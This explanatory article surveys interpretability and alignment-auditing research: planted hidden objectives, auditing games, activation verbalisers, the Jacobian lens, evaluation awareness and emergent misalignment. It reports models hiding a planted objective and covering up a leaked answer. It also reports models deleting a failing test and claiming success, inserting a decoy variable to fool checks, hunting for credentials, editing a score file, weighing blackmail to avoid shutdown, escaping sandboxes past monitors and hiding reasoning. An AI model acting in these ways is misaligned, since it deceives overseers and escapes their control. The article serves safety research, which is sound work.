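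A description that passes these tests can still miss part of a neuron's role if it covers only what activates the neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from the language model Llama 3.1. One neuron activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". An existing automated description of the neuron's inputs does not mention John.

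Shone, then in an Anthropic fellowship programme, and Dunlap, of Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view with a different method. It doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another.

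### From labels to predictions

Some interpretability researchers think the essay promises too much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Christopher Potts said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 per cent.

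Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because labelling a neuron is a small part of explaining what the model does with it. Suppose an auditor correctly labels one neuron "the user is mistaken" and another "agree with the user". The first might suppress the second in an honest model but have no effect on it in a flattering one, even though the labels would be identical. To predict the model's answer, the auditor needs to know how these neurons interact with each other and with perhaps hundreds of thousands of others. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that his findings are not a full solution.

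Descriptions may also fail in unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers originally wanted to use interpretability to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen. A description that agents derive from ordinary text might not hold for an adversarial prompt or a long task with tools, so its accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence of its accuracy in those cases.

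Neurons have so far had mixed success in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at Google DeepMind. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron before and after further training also helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in a model. The auditor has no labelled examples of these behaviours, so cannot train a classifier to detect them.

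## Finding a hidden objective planted in a language model

Researchers can judge how well a search finds unknown problems only if someone already knows what those problems are. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted an objective in a version of Claude, trained the model not to reveal it, and asked teams of researchers to find it. Olah's group had run a similar exercise with altered image classifiers, but this model could also give misleading answers to questions about itself.

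### Planting the objective

The planted objective was to give answers that reward models score highly. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers in place of human judges, and developers train the chatbot to earn high scores. If the reward model has a bias, the chatbot can learn to exploit it by giving answers that score well but users don't want. Marks and colleagues made up 52 biases for the experiment. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* gives two examples: a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whatever the dish, and a preference for Python code that names variables in a style Python programmers normally avoid.

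Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They followed the same three stages as the original:

1. They trained the model on invented documents that describe the biases, to imitate what a model might pick up from its general training text.
2. They trained it to exploit most of the biases in conversation, by making answers that exploited many of them more probable than answers that exploited few.
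3. They had another AI system try to extract a confession, then trained the model towards answers that concealed the objective and away from answers that revealed it.

Keeping quiet also served the objective, because one of the 52 supposed biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might have affected the model's behaviour.

Both teams left five biases out of the second stage to check that the model had learned something more general than a list of habits, so the model had met these five only in the documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues generated 100 prompts for each bias they tested, and found that training on the other biases also made the model exploit the five missing ones more often. When they trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, it did not generalise in this way. The test is good evidence that the biases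 share a cause, though that cause could be a tendency to do whatever the documents describe rather than an aim of pleasing reward models.

### Four teams and one feature

Four teams then investigated Marks's model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that such audits take teams of people a few days.

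Some of the auditors used sparse autoencoders and found features that were active when the model seemed to be considering its hidden objective, even during innocent conversations. In the replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues summed each feature's activation at the marker that opens the model's reply, across many prompts, and looked at the top 20. One of these features could lead to the diagnosis, because it was active wherever the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote.

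These habits have no topic in common, but the same feature was also active on the invented documents, both where they describe the biases and where they mention the Oxford study that supposedly discovered them. Tracing the feature from the conversations to the documents would show why the model had all these habits.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues already knew the hidden objective when they found the feature. They ran no blind exercise, so they could not say whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it. The feature's usual meaning would not have helped much, because in the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and to some extent to text about machine learning.

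### Separating the tools from the data

The last step of that search requires the training documents. In Marks's exercise, every team that had the weights also had training data, and the losing team had neither, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The summary of Wiblin's interview with Nanda credits the win to teams with sparse autoencoders, but this comparison doesn't establish that. Marks's team also trained its autoencoder on the planted documents, whereas the replication used a standard one.

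Prompting alone also revealed part of the hidden objective. Marks's team had trained the model to hide its objective when speaking as the assistant, but not when writing the user's side of the conversation. When auditors made it write the user's next message, it revealed the secret in 1.2 per cent of samples, so an auditor would need about 58 samples for an even chance of seeing this once. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant worked in 11.4 per cent of samples, reducing the number needed to about six. Neither method uses activations, but both require more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window allows. On the Llama replica, both almost never worked after the concealment training.

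Replacing the human teams with AI agents makes it easier to isolate the effect of a tool. People can play the game only once, because they then know the answer, but researchers can start an agent from the same point many times, with or without a given tool. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an Anthropic agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved Marks's game in 13 per cent of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

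Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning the game. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. This is the best evidence that interpretability tools helped in this game, but it comes from a single planted objective. The researchers had also used the game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its score.

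### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested whether the advantage holds more widely. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the model to conceal it either by only showing it evasive answers or by penalising confessions as well. This gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models.

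The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. It ran 16 times for each model and set-up. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tools used another language model to write many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results, without examining the target model's internals. They raised success to 58.0 per cent when the prompts were plain text for the target model to continue, 53.2 per cent when it had to write the user's messages, and 51.6 per cent when the tool supplied the first words of its reply. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because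 it used the methods too little. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the words they make more likely. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table gives the average change in success, in percentage points, when the agent had one of these tools as well as chat.

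| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Concealment training on evasive answers only | Concealment training that also penalised confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | +0.9 | −3.8 |

Internal tools therefore helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit. On those models, plain-text continuation with a helper reached 86.6 per cent, while the internal tools averaged 46.9 per cent. In the hardest group, which combined example conversations with penalised confessions, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

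The averages don't show some large differences between behaviours. Flattery and self-promotion appear in ordinary answers, so chat was enough to find them. Opposition to AI regulation appears only when specific laws come up. For one version of this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Autoencoder features related to AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

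Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped find it. Most of them read activations from 50 general prompts, which may contain little trace of a behaviour that only a particular kind of user triggers. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the simulated users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

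Sometimes a tool gave the agent a useful clue that it didn't follow up. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected test results without solving the problem. The autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools gave false clues. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent's overall success fell to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of these tools, so the results partly reflect Haiku 4.5's ability as an agent.

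### When an audit finds nothing

The AuditBench agent knew there was a behaviour to find, and in a real audit nobody would tell it which of its ten guesses was right. Finding no hidden objective may only mean that the search was poor, though Marks suggested that if people who are very good at finding hidden goals fail to find one, "that will provide some assurance".

A clean audit result is more reassuring if the audit is more likely to catch a hidden objective. Suppose the audit never raises a false alarm, and a developer initially believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the audit catches 87 per cent of hidden objectives, as the best tool did on AuditBench's easiest models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.5 per cent. If it catches 22 per cent, the average across tools for the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8 per cent.

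Including harmless models in the exercise at least tests for false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent audit five models. The auditors identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. However, the three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their aims, so the result provides little evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that does.

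It is harder to estimate the success rate for faults that nobody planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) showed how much the success rate can depend on the way a model is trained. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. An investigator using activation oracles identified the right quirk 41 per cent of the time on average. The rate was only 11 per cent when the team had worked the quirk into part of the original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, and 16 per cent when the model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

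More realistic models are not always harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage a model's ability to hold a normal conversation. They re-examined 19 of the models from the previous study and found that the logit lens revealed quirks better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Unrealistic training can therefore make a tool look better or worse than it would on a natural fault, depending on the tool and on what is unrealistic.

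Some planted faults may not have a clear natural counterpart. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* discusses models trained to sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose in tests of their abilities. It concedes that some of the planted sandbaggers were probably too similar to harmless models whose abilities nobody had fully drawn out. A real sandbagger might also not represent internally that it is doing badly on purpose, so a search for that representation would find nothing.

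In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent search ordinary conversations for odd behaviour that they had not planted, then edit the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers between 2 and 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

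A second agent then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. None of the three improved its predictions on either of two models, though all three kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted quirks are easier to spot because they show up as concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. An auditor can search the activations for concepts that don't fit the prompt. In the Gemma example, the cause was in the prompt, and the auditor needed to know that it produced the error. The tools usually described the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the connection in only 0.6 per cent of cases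 where an edit changed the behaviour.

Most of these behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and the tools might do better on more elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Anyone able to run the model could also have tested the edits directly. Anthropic uses these tools on its own models mainly where no such test is available, such as when judging whether a model suspected it was being evaluated but didn't say so. In these cases, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating the tools' evidence about causes as only suggestive.

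## Reading unspoken reasoning in Claude

Anthropic publishes a system card for each new Claude model, reporting what the model can do and how it might cause harm. For the 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied activations recorded while the model broke rules and while it took safety tests. Nobody had planted these behaviours. Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and developers read that text for signs of trouble, so Anthropic especially wanted to know what the model represented internally but did not write down.

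As part of this work, Anthropic chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and cheating on a task's scoring, then automatically flagged training transcripts in which one of them was unusually active. Claude sorted these into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria used to score its work. Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found this way, but never used the features directly as a training signal. Doing so would have risked producing a model whose internal workings only look right, which Olah had warned about.

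### Putting activations into words

An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activations at one position in a text and writes a few paragraphs describing them, whereas an autoencoder feature comes with a short label at most. Verbalisers are hard to train because nobody knows the correct description of an activation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, solve this by adding a second model, the reconstructor. It sees only the verbaliser's text and tries to reproduce the original activations from it. The pair forms a natural language autoencoder, in which a passage of text replaces the list of active features. If h stands for the activations, V(h) for the text and R for the reconstructor, training minimises the average of:

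loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Training works as follows:

1. Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplies the activations.
2. They practise on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The verbaliser learns to write the summary of a text from its activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
3. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions, and earns a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor can match the original activations.
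4. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to make smaller errors.

The reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after the practice stage, and 60 to 80 per cent by the end.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

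The descriptions contain many false details. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were right more often than those that appeared once. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes. These error patterns come from claims about the input, which anyone can check. It is harder to establish whether they also hold for claims about what the model was thinking.

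Some of those claims have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. An agent with a natural language autoencoder could also find the planted objective from Marks's auditing game without access to the training data.

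### The leaked answer

In one episode, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that number without disclosing its source. It also widened its reported margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

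No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, so Anthropic thinks the leak was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, and the verbaliser produced "I cannot undo seeing this information". When the model wrote that it had acted unintentionally, features for rationalising theft were active. When the model chose the margin of error, the verbaliser's text included "avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

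A person reading the model's written reasoning could have caught this cover-up without any of these tools, because the reasoning included the phrase about the margin. The internal evidence adds a plausible account of when the model began to conceal what had started as an accident. The weakest part of that account is the claim that it started as an accident, which relies on the absence of certain features from a dictionary that may be incomplete.

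In another episode, Anthropic told the model to complete a task without using macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used them anyway, and at the top of its code it added a variable that did nothing, called No_macro_used and set to "True". The model wrote nothing about anyone checking its work, but the verbaliser described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

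In a similar case, the model deleted a test file after its changes broke the test, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser referred to a grader at about 10 per cent of positions in the transcript, but Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser because the references were frequent, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. It did not test whether these representations of a grader influenced what the model did.

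### Recognising a test

If a model can tell that it is taking a safety test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. To measure how often this happens, Anthropic applied the verbaliser just before each of the model's replies in simulated conversations, and had another model judge whether the description referred to a test. It had first removed conversations that mentioned testing openly. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of this part of the card, gives the full breakdown:

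| Sign that the model recognised a test | Share of replies (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0 |
| Unclear | 9.4 |
| In the activations only | 6.5 |
| In the written text only | 0.8 |
| In both | 0.3 |

The model therefore recognised a test in at least 7.6 per cent of replies, usually without writing that it had. About 29 per cent of conversations in the same data contained some unspoken recognition. This share is higher because a single reply is enough for a conversation to count. If 6.8 per cent of replies showed signs of recognition in the activations, and replies were independent, 30 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one such reply.

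In one conversation, a simulated user of an illegal marketplace tried to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about the dangers of nuclear proliferation. The verbaliser described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

The verbaliser found signs of test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions at Anthropic, so it doesn't describe everything as a test. But ordinary coding is very different from a uranium sale, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms may be more common in real high-stakes conversations.

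The verbaliser also misses cases. The model mentioned a test in writing in 1.1 per cent of replies, and the verbaliser detected it in only about a quarter of those, or 0.3 per cent of all replies. In some of the others, the model may have recognised the test only partway through its reply, after the position the verbaliser read. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

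Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to validate the measure on Opus 4.6 by making conversations seem more or less like tests. Rewriting test prompts to sound like real requests generally lowered the measured awareness, and adding a direction for test awareness to the model's activations raised it. They concluded that researchers can use the measure to compare two tests, but did not conclude that a reading of 20 per cent means the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested.

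To test whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, Anthropic subtracted directions representing that awareness from the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview. It found one direction by comparing prompts in which an agent recognises a test with similar prompts in which it does not. Subtracting the directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased most, while following harmful instructions from the operator and deceiving users increased less. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with the directions subtracted, the model misbehaved less than the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did normally. Safety tests probably made Mythos Preview look somewhat better than it was, but this experiment gives no sign that the model behaves very differently when it is unaware of being tested.

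### Why deleting a bad feature can backfire

Anthropic ran similar experiments on reckless behaviour. In one coding session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points, most strongly when the model proposed reading the memory.

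Subtracting this feature and adding more of it both made the model search for credentials less. With the feature subtracted, the model didn't consider reading the memory and tried to do the task by ordinary means. With the feature added, it more often called the task unsafe and refused. If the feature were a warning that holds the model back, subtracting it should have made the model more aggressive, and if it drove the risky action, adding more should have done so. In some other cases, adding a moderate amount made bad behaviour more common, and only a larger amount led to refusals.

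Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both a risky action and disapproval of it. A small increase in the feature can make the action more prominent, whereas a large one triggers a refusal. Subtracting the feature removes both the action and the disapproval from the model's representation. That was harmless in this session because the model had an ordinary way to proceed, but deleting the feature would also deprive an auditor of a useful signal.

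Directions for emotions show more clearly how removing a direction could cause harm. Adding a direction for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked to. Directions for frustration, paranoia, and a cautious or perfectionist character had the opposite effect. Suppressing frustration to make an assistant gentler might therefore make it more reckless.

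Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, so an intervention that works on one version of a model may not work on the next.

### The Jacobian lens

A verbaliser is a large model that can make things up. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a simpler tool that uses a fixed calculation, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find concepts that a model could talk about, whether or not it does.

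The calculation starts with the activations h at one position in a middle layer. Changing one of these numbers slightly changes the activations in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. For very small changes, doubling the first change doubles the second, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix can describe the relationship. Each entry gives the change in one final-layer activation per unit of change in one middle-layer activation.

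A table from a single prompt mixes the usual effect of an activation with its effect in that particular context. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Multiplying h by J estimates what the activations would contribute to the final layer in a typical context. The model's own output table, W, then turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary:

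scores = W × norm(Jh)

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model always applies before its output. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

Suppose each layer has only two numbers. In the final layer, the first number stands for "spider" and the second for "ant", but the middle layer stores "spider" in its second number and has activations h = (0, 3). The older logit lens applies W directly to the middle layer, so it would wrongly give "ant". To compute J, we change the second middle number slightly. On one prompt, each unit of change raises the final "spider" number by 1.2 and the "ant" number by 0.5. On another, it raises "spider" by 0.6 and lowers "ant" by 0.3. The averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so Jh is (2.7, 0.3), and the newer lens correctly gives "spider".

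This method gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction, and only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can combine to form. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in a layer's activations.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

This small share has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, and swapped the two amounts. The model's answer changed from 8 to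 6.

Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" direction partly contained the number 8, so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

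The researchers also built directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer to 61 per cent of 90 questions, although it made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer to 28 per cent. That figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the swap from affecting the J-space later in the network.

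Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model worked on a Spanish passage, it called the language French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. When they removed the most active J-space contents, the model remained fluent, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero.

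### Words that surfaced in deception tests

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes what the lens showed when models had a chance to deceive someone. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". It showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as the model read about the shutdown.

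Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did after the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". This result is more worrying than the one for Mythos Preview, though it comes from one contrived scenario and an older model.

The lens also helped explain an incident from the testing of Opus 4.6. Someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values. In another model, which researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of its reply to an ordinary coding request. It showed no such words in an unmodified model.

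### Outside criticism and a partial replication

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most of the reviewers discussed how the work relates to theories of human consciousness, though Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

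Neel Nanda, who reviewed the method, was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. But he expected many false positives and thought the lens would be better at suggesting explanations of odd behaviour than at confirming them.

Nanda objected that removing the direction for "fake" in the blackmail experiment may also stop the model from writing the word. Since a model's output depends on what it has already written, this could change its later behaviour even if its unspoken assessment of the scenario played no part. Nanda still thought the effect was probably real, because Sonnet 4.5 avoided blackmail even when it didn't write that the scenario was fake. The same objection applies to suppressing test awareness in Mythos Preview, where written mentions of testing also fell.

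With two other researchers, Nanda tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from only 25 short prompts, which makes the method cheap enough for outsiders to use. The results were mixed:

| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model says it is thinking of | Weak effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
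| Finding and changing concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Changing a planned rhyme | Not replicated |
| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Not replicated |
| Intermediate steps in factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better |

Nanda thought the failures might be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model. The last result is a problem for the interpretation of the spider experiment, at least in Qwen, because a swap could still be changing the answer directly, as the sceptic suggests. Nanda suspected that his questions were too easy and that they used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. He still considered the core claims replicated.

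His team also found that, on ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese expressions for "what does this mean". When the researchers subtracted the directions for these expressions, Qwen more often missed the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and treated it as advice about breakfast. The lens may therefore sometimes show what a model is doing as well as the concepts it is using, though Nanda called the result preliminary.

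### What the tools can miss

A verbaliser can fill gaps with a plausible story, and an auditor who already suspects cheating is especially likely to believe a story about it. The lens can't make up a story, but someone has to interpret the list of words it produces. If "fraud" appears while a model reads about a bank, the word may only reflect the topic.

The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, usually a word or part of a word. An idea such as "behave well until the audit is over" has no token of its own. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases, but their main results use single tokens. The readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

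A more basic limit is that only some of the model's processing involves the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 tracks the length of a line of text to determine where to break it, but the count enters the J-space only when someone asks about it. If training made a harmful behaviour equally routine, the model might carry it out without any revealing word appearing in the lens.

The choice of layer also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reward models came up in the output of a natural language autoencoder near the middle of Marks's model, but not in that of an autoencoder two thirds of the way through, so an auditor who used only the later layer would have missed the central clue.

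Nanda pointed out that both methods rely on how a model represents words, so they may share an error even when they agree. It is safest to treat a reading as a lead and then look for evidence outside the activations, as Anthropic did when it searched the training data for the cause of the Russian replies.

### When models write less of their reasoning down

Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

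One of these properties is that models need to write down their working to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

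Reading only a model's actions is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs.

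Internal tools could help fill this gap because they do not depend on the model writing anything. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, though the model wrote only the answer. A 40-minute problem involves far more steps, and many of them may not correspond to single words. Future models may also reason for long periods in activations instead of text. Nanda warns that their representations could drift away from human language, which would make both tools less useful.

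### Effects on release decisions

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* explains that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding security holes in software. The findings about the model's internals do not seem to have decided the matter. Interpretability did play a part in an earlier decision about using the model inside the company. According to jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*, Anthropic kept the model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team that included interpretability researchers ran about a dozen checks.

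Anthropic reports in the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. The model also still recognises tests at significant rates but does not always say so. Anthropic nevertheless rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and only slightly worse than Mythos Preview's.

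## Tracing and changing an unwanted character learned in training

An auditor who finds a fault in a finished model still has to remove it. Olah hoped that understanding networks would help developers design the next model without that fault. Researchers have tried this on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow task badly makes it behave badly in general.

### A narrow fault that spreads

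In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole, without any comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time to questions unrelated to programming, which the original model never did. It said AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave malicious answers to such questions about 50 per cent of the time.

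The code alone does not explain this, because the same answers did not have a similar effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, since an assistant that slips security holes into code unasked looks malicious. Training on lists of numbers also caused some misalignment if another model had written them under instructions to be evil. These lists often included numbers such as 666 and 911.

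After about 40 training steps, an open Qwen model trained on insecure code began to show more misalignment than one trained on secure code. The insecure-code model was still improving at its programming task after that, so stopping before the misalignment appeared would have left it worse at that task.

### Comparing the model before and after

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A GPT-4o trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank. The team, at OpenAI, then looked for the cause inside the model:

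1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of the base model underlying GPT-4o.
2. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
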